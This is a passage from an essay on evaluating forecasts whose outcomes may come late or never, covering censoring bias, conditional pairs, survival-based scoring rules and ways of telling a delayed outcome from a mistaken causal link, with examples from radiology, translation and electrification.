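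Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of many forecasts that Y will follow X within five years. Half of the conditions are met before 2020, and the outcome follows in 50 per cent of those cases. The other half are met between 2020 and 2030, and the outcome follows in 90 per cent. Across all the cases, 0.7 is exactly right. But at the start of 2025, only the windows for conditions met before 2020 are sure to have closed. Those forecasts have a success rate of 50 per cent and an average Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. By 2035 all the windows have closed, and the average across all the forecasts is 0.21.

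The bias can also run the other way. If X arrives early because the whole field is advancing quickly, Y may be more likely to follow. An evaluator should therefore report results separately by when the condition was met, and shouldn't assume that the early cases are typical. Forecasters who think the date matters can give different probabilities for early and late arrival.

Another bias arises because a success can be counted as soon as the outcome occurs, but a failure can be counted only after the deadline. Suppose ten conditions are met at the start of 2023 and each forecast has a five-year window. By the end of 2026, four of the predicted outcomes may have occurred, but none of the forecasts can have failed. Counting only the settled forecasts would give a score of four out of four. With fixed windows, the evaluator should leave out all ten forecasts, including the four successes, until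 2028.

Some Metaculus questions, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole scheduled life of the question. If the landing happens early, the remaining time counts as zero in the average. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their scores by starting close to 100 per cent and lowering their forecasts later.

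### The branch that nobody observes

A conditional forecast usually implies a comparison. Ng's remark about 99 per cent accuracy was interesting because he thought people would keep typing if accuracy stayed at 95 per cent. Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023 to record both sides of such a comparison. Each pair combines two existing yes-or-no questions, the parent (the condition) and the child (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No.

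In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5 per cent of the search market by March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The site's forecasters gave Alphabet a 56 per cent chance of being below that value if Bing reached 5 per cent and a 44 per cent chance if it didn't.

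Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the question on the branch that didn't occur and doesn't score it. It scores the remaining question like any other when the child resolves. The table shows the four possible results, with Brier scores for comparison, although Metaculus uses scores based on the log rule.

| Bing reaches 5% | Alphabet falls below $1 trillion | "If Yes" question (56%) | "If No" question (44%) |
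|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Resolves Yes, Brier 0.19 | Annulled |
| Yes | No | Resolves No, Brier 0.31 | Annulled |
| No | Yes | Annulled | Resolves Yes, Brier 0.31 |
| No | No | Annulled | Resolves No, Brier 0.19 |

*Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* describes a later extension in which the child can be a number or a date. The condition is still a yes-or-no question, and forecasters give a probability distribution for each branch.

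The 12-point difference between the two forecasts is the most interesting part of a pair, but it never gets a score. If Bing stays below 5 per cent, a forecaster who said 99 and 44 per cent gets the same score as one who said 45 and 44, although the first thinks Bing matters much more. Scoring many pairs doesn't fully solve this. An evaluator could check all the "if Yes" forecasts whose parent resolved Yes and all the "if No" forecasts whose parent resolved No, but the two groups would be about different events.

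Even if both probabilities were right, the difference between them would not show that Bing caused Alphabet's decline. Metaculus says that a single factor may drive both parts of a good pair. The research organisation Ought had earlier run a series of such questions, for example on the level of the US stock market with and without Donald Trump's re-election. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought acknowledged that the causes are hard to disentangle completely but argued that the comparison is still informative about the effects of decisions.

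The unscored branch becomes a more serious problem when the forecast influences which branch happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. A funding agency wants Y to happen and must choose between two projects. The true chance of Y is 0.5 with project A and 0.25 with project B, and the agency always funds the project with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the agency funds A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 0.2 for A and honestly reports 0.25 for B, the agency funds B, and the expected score improves to 0.19 (lower is better), because an outcome with a chance of 0.25 is easier to predict than one with a chance of 0.5. The agency has then funded the worse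 project, and the false forecast about A can't be tested because A was not funded.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general. One remedy they discuss is for the agency to choose projects partly at random. For example, it could fund the project with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other project one time in ten, then divide each score by the probability of funding that project. The score for the less likely project is therefore multiplied by ten. On average, the forecaster receives the full penalty for both forecasts, whichever project is the favourite, so lying no longer helps. This works for small grants but not for a condition such as human-level translation, which nobody can bring about at random.

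Forecasts can also change the outcome directly. Hinton's would have done so if students had believed him and stayed away from radiology, leaving hospitals with more vacancies. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can avoid this problem by including people's response in the condition, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. Hinton could have said that if deep learning outdoes radiologists, and as many students enter the field as in 2016, vacancies will fall. An evaluator could then score the forecast without working out how many students had listened to him.

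## Scoring a forecast whose outcome may still come

With a fixed deadline, an outcome that comes a month late counts the same as one that never comes. An evaluator can avoid this if the forecast gives a probability for every possible lag between the condition X and the outcome Y.

Statisticians call an outcome that has not yet happened right-censored. If eight years have passed since the condition was met and the outcome has not happened, we know only that the lag is longer than eight years. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their methods also work for forecasts.

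### The price of being early

The survival function S(t) is the probability that Y has not happened by t years after X. Until Y happens, the log penalty is −ln S(t). Once Y happens, it is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the probability density at the actual lag, roughly the probability the forecaster gave to the year around it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas and cites an earlier proof that together they form a proper scoring rule.

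Take two forecasters who both expect Y to follow X. Forecaster A expects a lag of 3 years on average, and forecaster B expects 15. Both use an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of Y coming in the next year, if it hasn't come already, never changes. It is always 28 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B. With a mean lag of m years,

S(t) = e^(−t/m) and f(t) = (1/m) × e^(−t/m).

The penalty is therefore t/m before Y arrives and t/m + ln m once it does. After eight years without Y, A's penalty is 8/3 = 2.67 and B's is 8/15 = 0.53. If Y then arrives, A's penalty becomes 2.67 + ln 3 = 3.77 and B's becomes 0.53 + ln 15 = 3.24.

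Each year of waiting adds a third of a point to A's penalty but only a fifteenth to B's, so A falls behind by 4/15 of a point a year. When Y arrives, A catches up by ln 15 − ln 3 = ln 5, or 1.61 points, because A considered an arrival in any given year of waiting five times as likely. A therefore wins only if

(4/15) × t < ln 5, so t < 3.75 × ln 5, or about 6.0 years.

A defender of A can fairly say in year 8 that A was right but early, and the score shows how much A lost by being early. Just before Y arrived, B was 2.13 points ahead, because it had given 8.4 times as much probability as A did to a wait that long. When Y arrived, B's lead fell to 0.52 points, a factor of 1.7. If Y had come in year 12 instead, B would have finished 1.59 points ahead, a factor of 4.9.

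A penalty is meaningful only when compared with another forecaster's penalty for the same case. A density depends on the unit of time, so measuring the lag in months instead of years would add ln 12 = 2.48 to everyone's penalty after an arrival but would not change the penalties before it. The rise from 2.67 to 3.77 therefore does not mean that A did worse because Y came.

The penalty also depends on the starting date. If the wait in Hinton's case began in 2017, it had lasted about nine years by the end of 2026, and a forecaster with A's expectations would have a penalty of 3.0. If it began in January 2020, it had lasted nearly seven years, and the penalty would be about 2.3.

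### Leaving room for "never"

A and B are both certain that Y will come eventually. Forecaster C gives a 40 per cent chance that it never will, but agrees with A about the lag if it does. C's survival function is

S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 × e^(−t/3),

which is about 0.44 after eight years, so the penalty is 0.82. It can never exceed −ln 0.4 = 0.92 while Y is missing, and after about 13.5 years without Y it is lower even than B's. In return, C does worse than A by −ln 0.6 = 0.51 points whenever Y arrives.

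| Log penalty (lower is better) | A: mean 3 years | B: mean 15 years | C: 40% never, otherwise as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Y after 3 years | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| No Y after 8 years | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| No Y after 15 years | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Y arrives after 3 years | 2.10 | 2.91 | 2.61 |
| Y arrives after 8 years | 3.77 | 3.24 | 4.28 |

A forecast should state this share because people often describe A's and C's views in the same words, such as "Y tends to take about three years." An evaluator who has only that sentence cannot tell whether the penalty after eight years should be 2.67 or 0.82.

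The share also matters to anyone deciding whether to keep waiting. After eight years without Y, Y still has a 28 per cent chance of arriving within the next year under A. Under C the chance is only 3 per cent, because the probability of "never" has risen from 40 per cent to 0.40/0.44, or about 91 per cent. A hospital delaying hiring until Y arrives would probably keep waiting if it believed A and start hiring if it believed C.

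The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecast that includes this share. The institute asked a panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The panel also forecast the year of this agreement, assuming it happens by 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065.

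Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These are approximate, since the two answers are medians that may come from different experts. Someone who remembers only "the median is 2050" will think the experts gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by that year. If 2050 ends without AGI, the log penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the full forecast and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for the shortened one.

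Forecasting platforms sometimes treat "late" and "never" as one outcome. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* describes questions on which forecasters can put probability beyond the end of the date range. On a question about supersonic transport, any date after 2030 earned the same points and could count as "never". This doesn't harm scoring up to 2030, because until then nobody can tell whether the technology will arrive late or never. But a reader can't learn from the forecast whether to expect supersonic transport at all.

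### Which forecasts an evaluator can score on a fixed date

When Y arrives, the log penalty depends only on the density at that exact time, so a forecaster gets no credit for having put a lot of probability on the year before. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for coming close. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline s, where F(s) is the forecast probability that Y will have come by then, and the term in braces is 1 if Y did come by then and 0 if it didn't:

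CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{Y has come by s})² ds.

The result is in years, and lower is better. To calculate it, an evaluator has to know when Y came. The threshold-weighted version avoids this by adding up the squares only up to the evaluation date. In the example, after eight years without Y, the threshold-weighted score is 3.91 years for A, 0.52 for B and 1.41 for C.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, examine which scores remain valid when forecasts are evaluated on a fixed date. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where they work, a flood forecast may cover only the next seven days, and the river may not flood in that time. They show that the threshold-weighted CRPS and the matching version of the log score (the version used above) are proper for the period up to the evaluation date.

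The proof is a special case of a general theorem in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023). The evaluator replaces the lag with a capped lag, which is the true lag or eight years, whichever is shorter. After eight years, the capped lag is known in every case. The evaluator also caps the forecast by moving all probability beyond year 8 to year 8. Any ordinary proper scoring rule can then score the capped forecast against the capped lag.

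The cap also means that two forecasters who agree up to year 8 get the same score, even if one expects Y in year 9 and the other expects that Y will never happen.

Many forecasters give a single number instead of a full distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that an evaluator can still score this number if it is a quantile, such as the median, which is the time by which Y has an even chance of having come. Capping changes a median above eight years to eight and leaves a lower one unchanged. Their score for the median is half the distance between the capped forecast and the capped lag. The medians of A, B and C are 2.1, 10.4 and 5.4 years, so after eight years without Y their scores are 2.96, 0 and 1.31. B's zero means only that its median has not yet been contradicted. Prediction intervals with quantiles as endpoints can be scored in the same way.

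No such score exists for the mean lag. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80 per cent chance that Y will come after exactly two years. For the remaining 20 per cent, one expects it after 10 years and the other after 20, so their mean lags are 3.6 and 5.6 years. If the forecasts are scored in year 8, both forecasters expect the same data, with an 80 per cent chance of Y in year 2 and a 20 per cent chance of no Y so far. Any reported number therefore has the same expected score for both, so no scoring rule can make 3.6 the best answer for one and 5.6 the best answer for the other. The mean depends on what happens after the evaluation date, which the data don't cover. For C, the mean lag is infinite because there is some chance of "never".

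A forecaster who says "about three years" should therefore say that this is the median.

### What goes wrong when only the arrivals count

Scoring only the cases in which Y has already come also favours whichever forecaster expects the fastest change. Taggart and colleagues showed this with simulated data. They generated failure times for 10,000 products, each the sum of three random parts averaging three months, two months and one month. Five imaginary forecasters predicted when each product would fail:

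- Lucy knew only the overall distribution of failure times.
- Muli also knew the first part for each product.
- Hannah knew the first two parts and had the right distribution for the third.
- Penny knew the same two parts but thought the third would average half a month.
- Omar knew them too but thought the third would average three months.

Hannah's forecasts are the best by construction, so any sound method should rank her first. After four months, about 21 per cent of the products had failed. Scoring only those products ranked Penny first, because products that fail early tend to have a third part that happened to be short, and Penny always predicts a short third part. The threshold-weighted scores, which include the products still working, ranked Hannah first.

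| Average CRPS in months (lower is better) | Failed products only, at 4 months | All products, at 6 months | All products, at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Muli | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Lucy | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |

Omar beats Muli at six months and loses to him at twelve, and both results are valid. Omar has more information, which helps him forecast early failures, but his exaggerated view of the third part hurts his score later. A proper score guarantees that an ideal forecaster beats others with the same information or less, but which of two flawed forecasters scores better can depend on the date. Since nearly all real forecasters are flawed, an evaluator should publish scores for more than one date.

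Using the forecaster's own distribution to fill in the missing lags can also mislead. In simulations where the true distribution was known, Jonkers and colleagues found that scores with weights taken from the forecast could reverse the ranking.

Scoring can still be informative when a large share of outcomes is missing. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood-forecasting systems at 665 forecast times, and in more than 81 per cent of cases the river did not reach even the minor flood level within seven days. The systems' threshold-weighted CRPS still differed, at 3.29 hours against 3.74 (p = 0.031). Few people have made that many forecasts about the effects of new technology, so such clear results will be rare.

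### When to take interim scores

An interim score for a single forecast is weak evidence of its quality, because the forecaster who expected the longer lag is always ahead until Y arrives. B leads A after one year without Y, although A gave a 72 per cent chance to a wait of at least that long. If Y comes in year 4, B's lead of 1.07 points the day before becomes a lead of 0.54 for A the day after. A critic of A can always show B ahead by publishing soon after X.

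This problem comes from the choice of when to score, and the scoring rule is fair. If A's distribution is correct and the evaluator fixes the scoring date at two years after X, there is a 49 per cent chance that Y will have happened by then. Averaged over both possibilities, A's expected lead over B is 0.39 points. With ten independent cases, A would be ahead overall about nine times in ten.

Interim scores should therefore cover many cases and follow a timetable that the evaluator publishes before seeing any outcomes, such as the second, fifth and tenth anniversaries of X. Anniversaries give every case the same wait, as the results of Taggart and colleagues require. If the evaluator instead scores every case on one calendar date, the waits will differ between conditions that were met in different years. Jonkers and colleagues cover this situation, but they assume that the length of the wait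 carries no information about the lag beyond what the forecaster already knew. An evaluator who stops following a case because Y has begun to look unlikely violates this assumption.

Each new score replaces the previous one. The penalty after eight years already includes the first five, so adding the five-year penalty to it would count those years twice.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks follows a timetable of this kind in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every 1 January until 2050. Some are given a date such as "no earlier than 2028", and others are marked "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

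He departed from it in the summer of 2026, when he judged seven predictions before their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, six as correct and one as too optimistic. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he saw no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. He is very likely right, and he didn't pick only the easy cases, because he judged every open prediction due before 2030. But he chose when to judge them after seeing how things were going, and if driverless taxis did spread unexpectedly fast in 2027, his table would already have counted the prediction as correct.

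An evaluator testing which of two forecasters is better is more likely to reach a false verdict if they choose when to stop based on the results so far. A standard test at the 5 per cent level should wrongly declare a winner one time in twenty. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated an evaluator who planned to compare 600 forecasts but also checked after 150, 300 and 450, and stopped as soon as the difference was significant. The rate of false verdicts rose to 12 per cent, and to about 15 per cent with more checks, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

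Evaluators who want to check a forecast at any time can use e-values. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often anyone checks. When two forecasters have each stated a full distribution, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what has happened so far is an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes this for simple hypotheses in general.

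In the example, the e-value against A is 8.4 after eight years without Y, and it reaches 20 after 11.2 years. Someone who had checked every day could then reject A's forecast with at most a 5 per cent risk of doing so wrongly. An evaluator who had committed in advance to a single check could have rejected it about two years sooner, after 9.0 years, when the probability A gives to Y still not having happened falls to 5 per cent.

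With a long series of forecasts, an evaluator can also track the average difference between two forecasters' scores. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) shows how to calculate a range for this difference that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. The paper applies the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. The odds were better on average, but the range showed this clearly only after about 10,000 games. With a dozen forecasts about the consequences of AI, the range will be very wide, so fixing the evaluation dates in advance is more practical.

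## Telling a delay from a mistaken link

If the outcome hasn't occurred eight years after the condition was met, a score can show which forecaster expected a longer wait, but not why the outcome is missing. Something may be delaying it, or the condition may not lead to it at all. A student deciding whether to train as a radiologist needs to know which. The forecaster's own opinion is of limited use, because it is much more comfortable to admit being early than being wrong.

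### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such explanations in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). Specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada had forecast those countries' political futures, such as whether the Communist Party would stay in power or Quebec would leave Canada. Experts whose forecasts proved wrong claimed, among other things, that background conditions had changed, that only the timing was off, and that nobody should take political forecasting seriously.

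An expert can't use all of these defences without contradicting themselves. If nobody should take political forecasting seriously, then moving a failed forecast to a later date doesn't make it credible.

Tetlock grants that these defences may be sound. The separatists lost Quebec's 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so someone who had expected Quebec to leave could fairly claim to have been nearly right. Tetlock's later chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), distinguishes whether the defences are rational from how well they protect an expert's confidence. It reports that the experts tended to be overconfident and to cling to old beliefs, especially those who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

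The study can't show how many of the defences were true, partly because the condition was vague. Each forecast in effect depended on the circumstances the expert took for granted continuing, and an outsider couldn't check this. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the general problem in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). When a government adopts something close to the policy a forecaster had in mind and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always insist that it was not quite the right policy.

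Forecasters can claim after any miss that some obstacle delayed the outcome, whether or not that is true, so the claim is only weak evidence of a delay. An evaluator has to look for evidence of the obstacle itself.

### Why outcomes come late

A new technology often brings little benefit until people have invested in other things to go with it. The best-known example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. A forecast in 1882 that electricity would transform manufacturing would have looked badly wrong by 1900.

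David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why the large gains from electric motors were delayed. Factory owners already had working plants, where steam or water power drove the machines through long shafts, and scrapping these plants rarely paid. Many owners instead added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners could also alter one department without stopping the others.

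Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914–17. Its share of the power used in US manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades.

Office dictation has a small version of this problem. Many offices are better suited to typing than to talking, and the venture capital firm that fitted desks with microphones was paying to change that.

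Investment of this kind can also hide an outcome that has already begun. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that much of it goes into intangible assets, such as new ways of working, which official statistics measure poorly. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around new software, and output falls to 90, measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the ten workers are making something valuable. When the new procedures later raise output to 115, measured productivity growth is too high, because the procedures aren't counted as an input alongside that year's workers and machines. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

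After counting intangible assets related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9 per cent above the official figure. In the 2018 version of their paper, they found that the effects of AI-related investment were still "small but growing". But the J-curve can be used as an excuse, because a useless technology will also produce no measured gains in its early years. In a real J-curve, firms are spending heavily on reorganisation, so an evaluator can look for that spending to distinguish the two cases.

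In radiology, the software covers only some of the tasks. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, reports that most models detect a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover part of an ordinary day's work. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

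Narrow models cause a delay if broader ones later replace them. But even perfect diagnostic software would leave two-thirds of the present work, and a 50 per cent rise in demand would return the total to its present level. A forecaster who overlooked that remaining work made a mistake about the link, which waiting won't correct.

Radiology also shows how regulation and liability slow a technology down. In the United States, a company that retrains an approved model must get it approved again. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty system can harm far more patients than one careless doctor can. Gans considers this a real risk, not just a bureaucratic obstacle. If so, insurers will remain reluctant until the software is safe enough to insure, whatever regulators do.

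Reliability is the main obstacle for speech recognition in clinics. The Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* reports that even simple transcription tools for doctors' notes have run into trouble because they sometimes fabricate content. A doctor who has to check every line for invented symptoms saves less time than the average error rate would suggest.

A forecaster who blames poor reliability may be saying that the condition was not met. That would make the forecast void, which is a different defence from saying that the outcome is late. The evaluator should ask the forecaster to choose one defence, because the forecaster can't take credit for predicting the capability and also deny that it arrived.

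Finally, people may buy more of something when it becomes cheaper, as Waibel expected them to do with translation. Suppose that software halves the time needed to translate a page and the price also halves. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which means that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the number of pages by about ε per cent. Halving the price then multiplies the number of pages by 2^ε, and translators' total work becomes

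2^ε × 0.5

times what it was.

| Elasticity ε | Pages translated | Translators' total work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as much |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 1.41 times as much |

If the elasticity stays above 1, better software creates more work for translators, and a forecast that it will reduce their number will never come true. If the elasticity starts above 1 and falls below 1 once clients have translated nearly everything they want, employment will rise and then fall. The US figures fit this pattern, with growth until 2023 and a decline since. But they don't establish that a falling elasticity caused the decline, because the software also improved sharply around the same time.

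### The case for expecting long lags from AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI's effects on obstacles like these. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades, as they did with electricity and the internet, and expect people and institutions to keep control over those effects. They don't mean that AI is unimportant.

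They separate four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms adopt the products. The technology then diffuses through society, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

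Narayanan and Kapoor find the strongest evidence for slow diffusion where errors can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, and found that most still relied on decades-old techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

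They also expect delays where safety matters less, because people need time to change their habits and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, so they don't measure current use, but they illustrate the difference between having a tool and using it a lot.

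The essay also identifies cases with few obstacles. Large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation app, and the essay lists translators among the few occupations that have already lost a substantial number of jobs. An account that predicted long lags everywhere would therefore have been wrong about translation.

The essay is hard to score as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects AI capabilities to effects on society, and acknowledged many readers would find this almost tautological. That weaker claim can't explain why any particular outcome is late. The estimate that these effects will take decades is the part of the thesis that could turn out false.

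Scott Alexander replies for the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of change. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but doctors can consult a chatbot today without asking for permission. General-purpose AI fits into existing work much as a human assistant does, so it needs less of the reorganisation that delayed electricity.

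Alexander also doubts that slow learning from experience is a permanent limit. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He thinks this shows that current systems learn inefficiently from data, and that future systems may learn more efficiently. The adopters who matter most to his forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so he sees no particular obstacle to their using AI to speed up AI research. His group expected this to become self-reinforcing within two to ten years and to produce systems that could overcome the remaining obstacles.

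The dispute is partly about what counts as adoption. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. They add that many other medical uses are mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. As with the voice search figures, an evaluator has to decide whether to count users or measure how much they use the technology, and which uses to include.

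On self-improving AI, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system, such as the time a drug trial takes. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind.

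Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is sound, though limited. Early on, growth that will stay slow looks much like growth that is about to accelerate, so a few years of gradual adoption fit both views.

Speech, radiology and translation can't settle the dispute either. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that translation changed faster than radiology because its errors do less harm and it has no regulator. Alexander can say that translation changed quickly because clients were eager. Radiology is harder for him to explain, since an enthusiastic doctor can consult a chatbot but can't run a hospital without radiologists. But his main forecast concerns systems that take over AI research, which the software in these cases did not do.

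### Separating an explanation from an excuse

An evaluator should first ask whether the forecaster stated the background assumption before the outcome was due. Suppose that outcome Y can't follow condition X unless some assumption A also holds, for example that insurers will cover automated diagnosis. Then

P(Y|X) = P(A|X) × P(Y|X and A).

Since no probability is greater than 1, P(Y|X) can't be greater than P(A|X). A forecaster who gave Y a probability of 0.9 must therefore have given A at least 0.9. If A then fails, blaming A doesn't remove the error, because the forecaster was overconfident about insurers instead of about software.

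Hinton called his forecast "completely obvious" and mentioned no such assumption. If the outcome depended on regulators and insurers, their cooperation would have had to be obvious too. Gans and his co-authors have a better claim to the explanation because they responded to Hinton in their book *Prediction Machines* by listing five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term. These included choosing which image to take, interpreting the software's output and overruling it when necessary. Their list can't be used to defend Hinton's own forecast.

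Narayanan's "unless and until" also states an assumption in advance. Forecasters could easily abuse it if nobody could tell when a discontinuity had occurred, so they need a way to measure one. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will try to provide such a measure by regularly testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. The organisation also plans to study how fast AI spreads and what slows it down.

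An explanation first proposed after a forecast has missed may still be true. The evaluator should treat it as a new hypothesis and look for evidence that was not used to construct it. The most useful evidence comes from places where the proposed obstacle is weak or absent. If the obstacle delays the outcome, the outcome should appear in those places first.

| Claimed obstacle | Where it is weak or absent | What should happen there |
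|---|---|---|
| Offices built for typing | Offices with a microphone at each desk | People dictate more |
| Models that look for one finding | Screening for a single disease | Radiologists do fewer readings |
| Approval and liability rules | Countries with lighter rules | Software reads some scans alone |
| Fabricated text in transcripts | Casual messages, where errors do little harm | People dictate more |
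| Demand that grows as prices fall | Documents whose number the law fixes | Translators do less work |

For radiology, the best available evidence is the Swedish breast-screening trial, where software had to look for only one disease and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. This supports the claim that narrow models are an obstacle elsewhere, and it shows that better software can reduce the number of readings. The trial did not measure employment, so it is not evidence that fewer readings lead to fewer radiologists.

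Translation does better on this test. Clients on online freelance markets can switch to machine translation without a regulator's permission, and the amount of translation work there fell soon after the software improved. This suggests that machine translation did affect translators, contrary to the 2019 verdict, and that the effect was slow to appear in employment statistics.

The comparison can mislead if places without the obstacle differ in other ways. A country with lighter rules on medical software may also have too few radiologists and adopt the software for that reason. The evaluator should therefore compare places that are similar apart from the obstacle, or follow the same places over time.

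A further check is whether the outcome grows over time as the obstacle shrinks. Electrification fits this pattern. David and Wright found that in US industries in the 1920s, output per unit of capital improved more where electrification had gone further, and that this relationship strengthened over the decade. Productivity growth also sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Electricity was only part of the cause, though. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to both changes together. They could not have separated the two effects using national totals alone, but comparing industries helps because industries electrified to different degrees while the whole labour market was changing.

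Hinton's radiology forecast does worse on this check. US regulators had cleared roughly a thousand AI devices for radiology by early 2026, yet the need for radiologists had not visibly fallen. If a lack of approved products had been the main obstacle, some decline should have begun. The approved devices may well be too narrow, as a defender of Hinton could reply, but that is a different obstacle and needs its own test. A forecaster who names a new obstacle each time an old one disappears is making excuses, even if each obstacle is real.

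Ng's forecast needs no such defence yet, because its condition has not been met and nothing about the outcome is overdue.

### How the odds change during a wait

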